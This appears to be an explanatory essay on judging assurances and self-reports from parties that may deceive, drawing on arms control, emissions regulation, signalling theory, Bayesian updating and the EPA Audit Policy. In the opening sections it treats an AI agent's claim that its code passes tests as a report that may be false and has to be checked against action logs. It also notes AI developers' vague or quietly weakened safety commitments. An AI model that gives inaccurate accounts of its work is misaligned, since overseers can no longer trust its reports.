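# Verifying voluntary commitments and self-reports from parties with incentives to deceive

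## What an unverifiable assurance is and how it can mislead

An armed group announces its fighters have stopped laying landmines. A factory reports that its emissions stayed under the legal limit last year. An AI developer says it tested its newest model for dangerous abilities before release, as it had promised. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, reports that the code it wrote passes the tests.

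A mediator, a pollution regulator, the public and the programmer who will ship the code each have to decide how far to rely on one of these statements. In each case, the party making the statement benefits if people believe it, and the person deciding cannot simply go and check. Arms inspectors, environmental agencies and humanitarian organisations have dealt with versions of this problem for decades, and AI companies and their systems have recently created new ones.

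### The basic terms

An assurance is a statement by a party that it is complying, or will comply, with a rule or promise. The reporting party is the group, firm, state, developer or AI system that makes the statement, and the observer is whoever must decide whether to rely on it. Some assurances are voluntary commitments, which are promises about future conduct that no law required the party to make. Others are self-reports, which are a party's own accounts of what it has done, what it is or what state it is in.

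Compliance means doing what the rule or promise requires. UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), an arms control handbook from a United Nations research institute and a London verification centre, requires a party to meet all its obligations, so a state that meets nine out of ten is non-compliant. *On compliance* (1993), by the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues for judging a treaty regime as a whole more loosely, by whether overall compliance is "acceptable" given what the treaty is meant to protect. Under either standard, parties can comply without achieving the result people wanted. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

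UNIDIR and VERTIC define verification as the process of gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply. This definition is broad enough to include a party's own paperwork. When the party may be lying, it is more useful to define verification strictly, as testing an assurance against evidence that the reporting party does not control. For example, a regulator might be able to verify a factory's annual summary with its own sensor at the fence, but not with the factory's monthly spreadsheets.

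An assurance is unverifiable when the observer lacks the evidence to check it. The obstacle is usually limited access, money or technique, and these limits can change. For example, a state's claim that it has held no underground nuclear test is hard to check without instruments but much easier to check with a network of seismic stations. In early 2026, AI developers' assurances were still hard to verify. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes only limited outside assessment of whether developers follow their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. Most frameworks were recent, public information was scarce, and no standardised external audits existed.

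### Promises and reports

When a party promises "we will lay no more mines", the facts that would settle the promise do not exist yet. A report such as "we have laid no mines since March" is already true or false when the speaker makes it. The two statements sound alike, and observers often treat them alike.

A promise can be dishonest when it is made, because it implies that the speaker intends to keep it. An observer who wants to test that intention immediately can only look for signs of preparation, such as orders to the field, a budget, or people hired to do the work. Stronger evidence has to wait until the promise falls due, which may never happen if it has no deadline. Once it is due, the party can issue a report ("we ran the tests we said we would run"), which an observer can in principle compare with what happened.

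Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that a company's public pledge can create the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. An observer who knows that a company signed a pledge still knows very little about what else it did.

### Six ways to mislead

The plainest way an assurance can mislead is by being a lie. Philosophers still argue over the exact definition of lying, but under the traditional one, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by making a statement they believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In a Sartre story that the entry cites, a prisoner tells his captors that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking that he is somewhere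 else, but the comrade turns out to be there. By this definition, the prisoner lied even though his statement was true.

Outside facts alone cannot establish that a report was a lie. If the regulator's sensor reads over the limit, the factory's report was false. To show that it was also a lie, the regulator needs evidence of what the managers knew when they signed it, such as internal messages, a second set of readings or an employee willing to talk. The regulator often doesn't need this evidence, because the emissions are the same whether or not the managers lied, and the difference matters mainly for the penalty and for how far to trust the next report. Whether an AI agent believes or intends anything is disputed, but comparing its report with the log of its actions does not require settling that question.

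A party can also mislead without saying anything false. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, in *Artful Paltering*, call this paltering, "the active use of truthful statements to convey a mistaken impression". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She answers that he has been ill for a fortnight, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. The factory would be paltering if it answered a question about the whole site with an accurate figure for the main chimney. Some philosophers count paltering as lying, though the traditional definition does not. For an observer, this matters less than the fact that checking the statement will only confirm it. To expose the deception, the observer has to find what was left out, such as the other chimneys or the tests that went badly.

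A party can mislead by leaving something out of a true statement, which is one reason to ask for a complete list. Once a party has formally declared all its sites, an unlisted site makes the declaration false. The law can also treat silence as a false answer. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror stayed silent and kept his hand down in response to questions. His silence counted as a "no", and he was guilty of perjury.

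Other assurances are too vague for anyone to say what would contradict them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, read the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Wang and colleagues had the same problem when grading companies on their 2023 pledges to the White House. The pledges gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so the researchers first had to turn eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators.

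No inspection can expose a vague promise, because the inspector has nothing to compare the findings with. A reader can find the vagueness in the text by asking, before relying on the promise, what observation would count as a breach. Vagueness is not always intended to deceive. Stelling and colleagues grant that discretion may be pragmatic while the technology is uncertain, and treaty drafters often use general terms because they could not agree on anything more specific. Vague wording gives an observer equally little to check whether or not it was meant to deceive.

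A false assurance can also be an honest mistake. The factory's sensor may have drifted, or a state may have misread the rule. UNIDIR and VERTIC expect some non-compliance to come from genuine misunderstandings or disagreements about what a treaty's terms mean. Independent measurement will expose a wrong figure, and comparing the state's interpretation with the text of the rule will expose a misreading, but neither shows that the mistake was honest. Errors in both directions suggest that it was, since a party that distorts its numbers on purpose has little reason to make itself look worse. So does a record of the party relying on the same wrong figure in its own decisions and being harmed by it.

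A spokesman may sincerely give a false assurance because nobody told him what was happening lower in the organization. A commander who signs a pledge on landmines may be a week's travel from the unit that has them, and an executive may vouch for a test without knowing that a team under deadline cut it short. Neither has lied under the traditional definition, though a subordinate may have lied to them. Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. A government that signs a treaty on air pollution is promising to change what power stations and drivers do, and it may lack the officials, money or technical knowledge to deliver.

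Questioning the leader more closely does not help here, because he will repeat what he sincerely thinks. The evidence has to come from lower down, through visits to places the observer picks, interviews with junior staff or field units, and raw logs instead of summaries. It also helps to check whether the leader could have known. In large organisations, leaders usually find out through internal audit, and seven of the twelve AI frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on involving it.

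Lastly, an assurance can mislead when a party makes a promise sincerely but later drops it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in AI governance, describes how this can happen among AI laboratories. The companies revise their commitments unilaterally, and when one weakens its safety standards, the others face market incentives to follow. No company has to lie at any stage, so even a perfect test of sincerity would correctly find the promise sincere on the day it was made.

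Observers can expose a dropped promise by comparing a dated copy of the original text with the current one, and by checking conduct again after circumstances have changed. Stelling and colleagues made this comparison and found that some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification. They add that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening when companies publish no log of changes with reasons. Timing helps somewhat, because a company that announces and explains a revision before acting on it gives observers a chance to object, whereas rewriting the text after the deadline has passed does not.

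### Two ways for the observer to be wrong

An observer can believe a party that is violating its promise, or disbelieve one that is keeping it. Most discussion of deception concentrates on the first error because of the harm it can do. Mines stay in the ground or pollution goes on, other people may drop precautions they would otherwise have kept, and rivals who complied lose out to one who did not. Verification can make things worse if it is weak enough for a violator to pass. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that a state could use an inspection system to claim a "clean bill of health", though they think this danger is relatively rare.

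Disbelieving a party that is complying also does harm, though this harm is easier to overlook. The observer uses up inspectors' time and political capital on a party that has done nothing wrong. If it imposes sanctions or abandons its own commitments in response, it may destroy an arrangement that was working. The complying party also learns that honesty brought it no benefit, which may make it less willing to cooperate later. UNIDIR and VERTIC therefore treat verification as a way for compliant parties to demonstrate their compliance, as well as a way to catch cheats. They also want procedures that keep "ill-founded suspicions" from growing into disputes that undermine the treaty.

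Given the same evidence, an observer who demands more proof before believing anyone will be fooled by fewer violators but will reject more compliers. Only better evidence reduces both errors. Until it is available, how much proof to demand depends on how much harm each error would do. UNIDIR and VERTIC tie the certainty of detection that a system aims for to the danger of a breach. For a weapons treaty, that means catching a serious violation early enough to respond. For a coding agent, it can mean rerunning the tests, which may take a few minutes, so there is little reason to tolerate either error.

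Observers most easily slip from caution into the second error when evidence is missing. In the scoring by Wang and colleagues, a zero meant that their search found no public document good enough to show that a company had met an indicator. They note that a company might have complied and published nothing. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up an AI model, and a company could have a sound security reason for keeping those practices quiet. The evidence doesn't justify reading a zero as a broken promise, or a press release as a kept one. An observer can say "not shown", and arms control practice allows for this by treating a suspicion of non-compliance, an allegation and a finding as separate things.

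### Why a motive is not proof

When a party benefits from being believed, its statement is weaker evidence, but that doesn't mean the statement is false. A factory profits if the regulator thinks its emissions are under the limit, whether or not they are, so a violator would make the same report as a compliant factory. After hearing the report, the regulator should be about as confident that the factory complies as before, and should not take the report as evidence of a violation. Probability theory gives this point an exact form.

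By contrast, if filters are ruinously expensive, the factory has a motive to violate, which gives the regulator some reason to suspect it before anyone there has said anything. But the factory also has motives to comply and report honestly, because it can never be completely certain that a violation will escape notice, or escape it for long, and the penalty for a false report may be much worse than the penalty for the smoke.

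People have long argued about how much to trust states by default. One camp holds that nations generally keep their agreements, and the other that they break them whenever it suits them. Chayes and Chayes think evidence cannot decide between these as general claims, and they call both assumptions. They choose the first, partly because compliance problems very often do not come from deliberately calculating advantage. They also cite the political scientist Robert Keohane's survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations, which identified only forty theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and there was a serious question whether to honour it.

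That number is weak evidence because it covers only one country and counts promises that had become inconvenient, not promises that were broken. If most commitments never become inconvenient, a good general record is little evidence of how a party with a strong reason to cheat will behave. The assumption was also developed for states, which negotiate their obligations at length and mostly sign agreements they expect to keep. Applying it to a firm or an armed group would require a new argument.

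The lack of a motive to deceive does not show that a report is accurate either. Lies and selective truths require an intention to mislead, but a report can also be wrong because of a mistake or ignorance. For example, a plant manager with nothing to gain from a low reading can still pass on the number from a broken sensor.

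## How far a statement should change an observer's belief

Regulators can use Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how little a factory's report that it complies should change their belief.

Suppose the regulator initially believes there is a 60% chance that the factory complies. Of the factories that comply, 99% report "we comply". Of those that violate, 90% report the same, and the rest have managers who won't sign a false statement. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the party complies than if it does not. Here it is 99% divided by 90%, or 1.1.

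The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the chance of compliance divided by the chance of violation. A 60% chance is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The report raises the odds from 1.5 to 1.65, which is a probability of about 62%. If violators sent the report just as often as compliers, the ratio would be 1 and the regulator would learn nothing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such evidence neutral because it leaves every observer's belief unchanged. Milgrom also points out that the form of a signal makes no difference in itself. A report signed by the chief executive should change the regulator's belief more than an unsigned one only if violators find the signature harder to get than compliers do.

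Now the regulator sends an inspector, whose visits catch 70% of violations and raise a false alarm at 5% of compliant factories. The inspector finds nothing wrong. A compliant factory had a 95% chance of that result and a violating one had a 30% chance, so the result multiplies the odds of compliance by about 3.2, the likelihood ratio. A second clean inspection, if independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 3.2 again.

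| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio of the new evidence | Odds of compliance | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.5 | 60% |
| The factory reports "we comply" | 1.1 | 1.65 | 62% |
| One clean inspection | 3.2 | 5.2 | 84% |
| A second clean inspection | 3.2 | 16.5 | 94% |

If the first inspector had reported a violation instead, the regulator's confidence would have dropped from 62% to about 11%. This inspector's report of a violation is much stronger evidence than his report of compliance, because he rarely accuses a compliant factory but often misses a violation. Similarly, the absence of the factory's own report is stronger evidence than its arrival. Only 1% of compliers fail to send it, against 10% of violators, so a missing report should lower the regulator's confidence from 60% to about 13%.

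An observer can multiply the ratios only if the two inspections are independent, so that a violator who got past the first inspector still has only a 30% chance of getting past the second. If both inspectors announce their visits and look in the same building, a factory that hid its violation once can hide it again, and the second visit adds little evidence. The same problem arises whenever pieces of evidence share an origin, so a factory's monthly statement that it complies, repeated for a year, should not count as twelve independent pieces of evidence.

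In practice the regulator has to estimate all these percentages. Whether 90% or 99% of violators send the report makes little difference, but the inspector's skill matters a lot. If his visits catch only 40% of violations, two clean visits raise the regulator's confidence in compliance to about 81% instead of 94%. The starting point also matters. A regulator who began at 20% would reach only 73% on the evidence in the table, so two observers can agree completely on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether the factory complies.

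### When to rely on an assurance

Whether 84% is enough depends on what is at stake. Let G be what the observer gains by relying on an assurance that turns out true, and L what it loses by relying on one that turns out false, both compared with not relying on it at all. If p is the probability of compliance, relying pays on average when p × G is larger than (1 − p) × L. Rearranged, the rule is to rely on the assurance only if

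p > L / (L + G)

Suppose a false assurance would do nine times as much harm as a true one would do good, so L is 9 and G is 1. The regulator then needs to be 90% confident that the assurance is true. One clean inspection raises its confidence to only 84%, and a second raises it above 90%. One clean inspection would be enough if the inspector caught 83% of violations.

With these stakes, a regulator that can afford only one visit from the original inspector should skip it. Even a clean result would leave the regulator's confidence below the threshold for relying on the factory, so the visit couldn't change its decision. Two clean results would change it. The chance that both visits come back clean is about 60%, and being able to act on that result is worth about 0.26 on the scale where G is 1, so the regulator should pay up to that much for the pair.

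If L and G are equal, the bar is 50%. The regulator's confidence was already above that before the factory said anything, so it is that prior confidence, not the factory's statement, that makes relying on the factory reasonable. If L is 99 times G, the bar is 99%, and the regulator needs four clean inspections to reach it. G includes the harm of disbelieving an honest party, so an observer who forgets that harm will set the bar too high.

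### Cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk if making it is no harder or riskier for the speaker when it is false than when it is true. It can still carry information if the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much. In that model, the speaker knows the exact truth but in effect reports only a range that contains it.

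*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), part of an MIT economics course, sets out the standard example, illustrated here with a hypothetical village. The village reports how many mines are in its fields, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for the worst case. Every level is equally likely. An agency then decides how much clearance work to do, also from 0 to 1, and wants the work to match the contamination exactly. The village wants 0.1 more than that, but no more, because nobody can farm while the crews are there. This 0.1 is the village's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the work done and the work it wanted.

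If the agency believed exact figures, a village at 0.5 would report 0.6. The agency would learn to subtract 0.1, villages would respond by adding 0.2, and soon the figures would mean nothing. A cruder report would still be informative. Suppose the village says only "light" or "heavy", and the agency takes "light" to mean anything up to 0.3 and "heavy" to mean anything above it. The agency responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A village at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, halfway between the two, so it doesn't mind which it gets. A village at 0.2 wants 0.3, so it truthfully says "light", because 0.15 is closer to what it wants than 0.65.

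The village cannot credibly use three grades. In this example each range has to be 0.4 wider than the one below it, which is four times the bias, and three such ranges do not fit between 0 and 1. With two grades and a bias of b, the dividing line falls at 1/2 − 2b, so the "light" range shrinks as the bias grows. At a bias of 0.25 or more, that range is gone and the agency learns nothing from the village's report.

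Most assurances of compliance are less credible than the village's report, because the factory wants the regulator to conclude that it complies however dirty it is. Wolitzky gives the example of a speaker who always wants a "yes", whose cheap talk conveys nothing. Even where talk could carry information, there is always another equilibrium in which the speaker babbles and the listener ignores him. It is an equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

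An observer can sometimes get around this by asking a question where the speaker doesn't care which answer the observer believes. Wolitzky describes a model by the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but does not care which good he sells, so he can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a company's ranking of two of its products may be more informative than its praise for either. Wolitzky doubts how robust such results are. If the seller makes slightly more money on one of the goods, he will probably recommend that one.

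### Costly signals

A party that cannot persuade anyone by talking can try doing something costly. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses education to show when this works. In its model, half the workers produce 1 unit of value, the other half produce 2, and an employer cannot tell them apart. Getting y units of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else.

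A less productive worker gains 1 in wages by reaching the required level of education, at a cost equal to that level, so he won't do it if the level is above 1. A more productive worker pays half as much, so he will do it if the level is below 2. If the level is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, and the employer can infer productivity from it perfectly, even if it teaches them nothing useful.

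An expensive act is therefore informative if being believed is worth more than the act costs a complier and less than it costs a violator. A high cost alone is not enough. Lavish advertisements about clean air cost a violating factory as much as a compliant one, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1. Suppose instead that a factory posts a bond of 10 units, which it forfeits if the inspector from the earlier example reports a violation. A complier expects to lose 0.5, because of the 5% chance of a false alarm, and a violator expects to lose 7. If being believed is worth 3, only compliers will post the bond.

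Compliers bear the cost of signaling. In Spence's example, an employer who could not distinguish the workers would pay everyone the average, 1.5. Once education separates them, the less productive workers get 1, and the productive ones get 2 minus the cost of their education, which is also less than 1.5. Both groups are worse off than with no signal. An observer who demands costly proof should consider the burden on honest parties, especially if a less burdensome inspection would provide the same information.

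Spence also notes that a signal can separate people for one kind of job and not for another. Likewise, a factory's bond on its chimney emissions is no evidence about what it puts in the river.

Spence calls facts about a party that it can't change "indices," a term he takes from Robert Jervis's work on international relations. A power plant, for example, can't switch from coal to gas for the week of an inspection. Indices are hard to fake, but they describe a whole class of parties, so they are mainly useful for setting an observer's starting probability.

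### What silence implies

When a party can prove good news, its silence is evidence of bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box. He can say as much or as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If he says there are at least six, a careful buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller foresees this, so he states the true number.

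Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything that matters. If this held everywhere, a regulator would only have to punish false statements and would never need to require disclosure.

The argument applies only to claims that someone can check cheaply. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which any jeweller can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to test. If proving that a product is good costs a seller more than the proof would earn, sellers of good and bad products both stay quiet, and a buyer learns nothing from their silence.

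The observer also has to know that the party has the information. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, the seller's test of his product sometimes gives an inconclusive result. A seller with a good result announces it, while one with a bad result says nothing, so he can't be told apart from a seller whose test was inconclusive. Suppose the regulator from the earlier example, who starts with a 60% belief in compliance, deals with factories that can prove a good reading but can't prove that they have no reading. If every factory has a reading, silence means a violation. If 80% have one, silence leaves a 23% chance of compliance, and if only half do, it leaves 43%. A factory that fears a bad reading therefore has a reason not to measure. A regulator can stop factories from hiding bad readings this way by requiring the measurement, or by having factories register each test before they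 run it.

In Milgrom's model, a salesman cannot hide that he is withholding information, because the model assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom calls this an extreme assumption. In practice, an observer who sees three good test results often can't tell whether the company ran three tests or two hundred. Knowing the total helps even if the observer has no time to read all the results. In a second version of the model, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, and the salesman shows him the most favourable ones. The buyer knows how many there are in all, so he can at least infer that the rest are no better than the worst he saw.

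The argument also requires that silence have no innocent explanation. An AI company, for example, may have security reasons for not describing how it protects its model weights. It requires sceptical observers too. If buyers assume that an unlabelled box holds an average number of apples, every seller with a below-average box will profit by leaving off the label.

Grossman suggests that a seller who cannot prove a claim about quality can guarantee the result instead. A buyer can't easily check how well a manufacturer built a car, but he can tell when it breaks down. A lawyer can't convey everything about her past cases, but she can offer to charge $10,000 if she wins and $1,000 if she loses. In Grossman's model, a buyer with a full guarantee doesn't need to judge quality, and a seller who offers less reveals that he expects to pay out. This requires that the seller's quality alone determine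 how often things go wrong. If a mine turns up in a field after an armed group has promised to lay no more, someone else may have laid it, so the group would be unwise to guarantee that none will appear. A guarantee is also worthless if the party giving it couldn't pay.

### Specific claims and admissions

The disclosure argument assumes that lying is impossible, and the theory of cheap talk assumes that it carries no penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models the case in between, where a speaker can lie but incurs a penalty for it. Most real assurances are of this kind, and their wording affects how large the penalty for a lie would be.

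A violator can safely say "We take emissions seriously" because no fact could contradict it, so the statement shouldn't change a regulator's belief about whether the party is complying. A violator takes a real risk by saying "The sensor on the east chimney never read above 40 between 1 and 31 March, and the county has the raw log", because the regulator can check the log and a single reading of 45 would refute the claim. Fewer violators will therefore say it. If half of compliers would make such a claim but only a tenth of violators would, the likelihood ratio is 5, and a regulator who thought compliance was 60% likely should raise that to 88% before opening the log.

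Detail makes a claim more believable only if somebody might check it and the party would suffer if the claim turned out false. Otherwise a liar can add dates and figures without risk. A specific claim also covers only what it mentions, so the regulator in this example has learned nothing about the west chimney or April. The wording can also reveal more than the party intended. Milgrom observes that when a salesman says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it does not exceed it by much. Similarly, a company that reports "at least 90% of sites inspected" has probably not inspected 99%.

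A statement against the speaker's interest can justify a larger change in belief. Suppose the factory reports that it exceeded the limit in March. A compliant factory has almost no reason to say this, and might do so by mistake one time in a thousand. If 5% of violators would admit it, the likelihood ratio is 1 to 50, and the regulator's confidence that the factory complies falls from 60% to about 3%, whereas the factory's claim to comply changed that confidence by two percentage points.

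Theorists have used the same idea to predict which pattern of cheap talk will arise. Wolitzky reports an argument by the economists Chen, Kartik and Sobel that a speaker known to want more can credibly "confess" to needing the least. In the mine example, suppose the agency ignored all reports and gave every village 0.5. A village with no mines wants only 0.1, so it would rather admit that its fields are clean and get nothing than get 0.5. The agency has good reason to believe it, because villages otherwise push for more work. The agency is therefore unlikely to keep ignoring every report, and the pattern with "light" and "heavy" reports is more plausible.

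The factory is different, because it always wants the regulator to think it complies. If it confesses, something must have made confessing worthwhile, such as a lower penalty for firms that come forward or a fear that the regulator already knows. Before giving an admission extra weight, the observer must work out what the speaker stood to gain from it. A firm may admit a small spill so that nobody looks for a large one. Its admission is good evidence of the small spill but very little evidence that there were no others. Even admitting something terrible can serve the speaker's interest. For example, an armed group that wants to look strong may claim an attack it did not carry out.

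## When reporting one's own violations pays

A factory that has broken its emissions limit may report itself to the regulator if it expects to be worse off staying silent. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when this happens and how it affects the number of violations.

In their model, a violator that says nothing pays a fine F if the regulator catches it, which happens with detection probability p. A violator that reports itself pays a smaller fine for certain, and the regulator doesn't examine it. A risk-neutral firm, meaning one that cares only about its average cost, reports itself only if

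reduced fine ≤ p × F

Suppose the full fine is 100,000. If the regulator catches one violation in five, a firm that stays silent pays 20,000 on average, so it will report itself if that reduces the fine to 20,000 or less. If the regulator catches only one in twenty, the reduced fine can be no more than 5,000.

### Why leniency depends on inspection

A discount for confessing doesn't encourage violations if the regulator sets it correctly. When p is 0.2 and there is no discount, a firm violates if it would gain more than 20,000. With a reduced fine of 20,000, the threshold is the same. A firm that would save 15,000 by leaving out its filters still complies, and one that would save 30,000 still violates, but now it confesses. If the regulator cut the reduced fine to 5,000 without changing p, the first firm would leave out the filters, confess and come out 10,000 ahead.

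The regulator gains because it no longer has to look for the firms that confess. Suppose it examines a fifth of 1,000 factories, or 200. If 200 violators report themselves, it can examine a fifth of the remaining 800, or 160, and deter violations just as well. Confession can also get a spill cleaned up sooner. A firm that dislikes risk gains too, because it will prefer a certain loss of 20,000 to a one-in-five chance of losing 100,000.

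When the scheme works perfectly, every violator has confessed, so the inspectors visit only compliant factories and find nothing. If a regulator therefore cancelled the visits as a waste of money, p would fall to zero and no firm would have a reason to confess.

Even a complete amnesty achieves little when p, the probability of detection, is low, because confessing has costs besides the fine. If the fine is 100,000 and the regulator catches one violation in a hundred, staying silent costs a firm 1,000 on average. A firm that would have to spend 3,000 on lawyers and paperwork to confess will keep quiet even if the regulator waives the whole fine.

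Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why real violators often stay silent. In their view, the discount is frequently too small. Some firms underestimate their chance of being caught, or don't know they have broken a rule. Others know they are unusually hard to catch. This last group matters most to an observer, because a regulator usually offers the same terms to many firms. If it sets the reduced fine at 20,000 because it catches a fifth of violations on average, a firm that knows its own chance is 5% will not come forward. Confessions therefore come disproportionately from firms the regulator had a good chance of catching anyway.

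### The Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered firms a bargain of this kind, the Audit Policy, since 1995. The policy was partly a response to complaints from industry. Firms that searched their own plants for violations created records that an employee could leak or a court could demand, which gave some firms a reason not to look.

EPA (2000) explains in the current version of the policy that a civil penalty has two parts. One part recovers the economic benefit the violator gained by not complying. The other, the gravity-based part, depends on how serious the violation was. A firm that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays none of the gravity-based part, but EPA can still collect the economic benefit.

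According to EPA, the firm must find the violation through an audit or a compliance management system, not through monitoring the law already required. It must disclose the violation in writing within 21 days and before a regulator would probably have found it. It must normally correct the problem within 60 days, take steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. Repeat violations don't qualify, nor do those that caused serious harm, may have presented an imminent and substantial danger, or broke an existing order. A firm that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets 75% off the gravity-based part of the penalty. EPA also won't recommend criminal prosecution of a firm that discloses a crime in good faith and meets the other conditions.

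The policy is still in force. EHS Daily Advisor quotes EPA as saying that nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures between 1995 and 2020, or about 1,100 a year. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) counts 538 disclosures or agreements with new owners in the 2025 fiscal year, covering violations at 957 facilities. Most civil disclosures now go through an online portal that processes them automatically. The National Law Review reports that EPA's inspector general has recommended national guidance for screening them for signs of criminal conduct or imminent hazards.

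EPA's wider approach to enforcement has changed more than the policy has. In the memorandum *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*, Pritzlaff (2025), then acting head of the enforcement office, tells staff to promote self-reporting and voluntary audits and to seek compliance by the quickest and cheapest route. Staff must also get approval from the head of the office before they propose third-party audits or monitoring in a settlement. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, a firm that expects gentle treatment if EPA catches it has less to gain by confessing.

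Sources disagree about how much of an enforcement threat remains. EPA reports nearly 8,300 inspections in fiscal 2025, the second-highest number in eight years. EDGI, a research group critical of the agency, counts fewer inspections than under the Biden administration and finds that 71% of the cases begun and settled in the new administration's first year brought no penalty. The periods differ, since fiscal 2025 began in October 2024, before the new administration took office. Bogardus (2026) reports in *Trump EPA touts enforcement ex-staffers credit Biden* that former officials attribute EPA's results to the previous administration.

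### What firms confess

EPA has cited the number of disclosures as evidence that the policy works. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) looked instead at what firms had disclosed. They compared about 3,400 violations from 137 Audit Policy cases between 1994 and 1999 with the violations that EPA had found by its usual methods in the same years, which came from more than 17,000 administrative cases and about 1,000 court cases.

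Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations, against 17.0% of those that EPA found itself. Breaches of a single legal duty, to notify the authorities about hazardous substances on a site, made up 58% of the disclosed violations and almost none of the others. In one case, the telephone company GTE disclosed 511 failures at 229 sites to give notice of batteries containing sulfuric acid.

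Reporting failures can be serious, for example when firefighters don't know what is in a burning building, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared fines. The penalty that EPA proposed before any discount averaged $5,674 per disclosed violation, against $17,800 in administrative cases and $527,236 in court cases. The gap mostly remained when they compared violations of the same law. For example, failing to submit one kind of chemical report drew an average of $13,103 if the firm disclosed it and $19,845 in an administrative case.

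These figures have weaknesses. About half of the ordinary cases had no recorded fine, and three very large cases accounted for 1,493 of the disclosed violations. The comparison group contains only the violations EPA's inspectors found, which depend on where they looked. The comparison shows that firms disclosed different things from those EPA found, but it doesn't show how many serious violations the disclosing firms withheld.

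The way the policy divides the fine could produce this pattern even if no firm set out to deceive. A firm that confesses still owes the economic-benefit part of the fine, so it gains by confessing only if that part is smaller than the expected fine for staying silent, p × F. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that the size of the fine cancels out of this comparison, so the firm confesses when the gravity-based share of the fine exceeds its chance of escaping detection. The table applies this rule to two hypothetical violations with the same total fine.

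| | Missing form | Illegal emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Gravity-based part, which EPA waives | 95,000 | 40,000 |
| Economic benefit, which the firm still owes | 5,000 | 60,000 |
| Detection probability above which confessing pays | 5% | 60% |

A firm saves very little by not filing a form, far less than it can save by not installing pollution controls. GTE's economic benefit from its violations was only $52,264, and EPA waived a gravity-based penalty of $2.38 million. By this rule, GTE would have gained by confessing even if it thought its chance of being caught was only about 3%.

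Other features of the law also favour confessing minor violations. A firm that admits illegal emissions is more exposed to lawsuits from private citizens than one that admits missing a deadline for a form and then files it. Missing forms may also be easier to find than leaks. The policy excludes violations that did serious harm and those that a firm finds through required monitoring, which probably rules out many breaches of emissions limits. However, according to EHS Daily Advisor, EPA refused relief because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times in 25 years. Firms with such serious violations may have known they wouldn't qualify, or preferred to say nothing.

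### Whether the threat of inspection produces confessions

The model predicts that more inspection will bring more confessions, but studies of the Audit Policy have produced conflicting evidence on this. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that firms disclose when they expect to be caught. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them.

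By contrast, Stretesky (2006), in *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. He compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used the policy but had been caught breaking an environmental law in the same period. Large companies were more likely to use the policy than small ones, and, as in Pfaff and Sanchirico's data, companies tended to use it for violations of reporting requirements. Stretesky concluded that agencies can do relatively little to increase self-policing.

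His choice of comparison group may explain the difference. It included only companies that regulators had already caught, and regulators catch many violators by inspecting them. Suppose regulators have inspected half of 1,000 violating firms, and 10% of the inspected firms disclose their violations, compared with 5% of the others. Inspection has doubled the disclosure rate, and 50 of the 75 disclosing firms, or two thirds, have been inspected. But if two thirds of the firms that regulators caught had also been inspected, comparing the two groups would show no effect.

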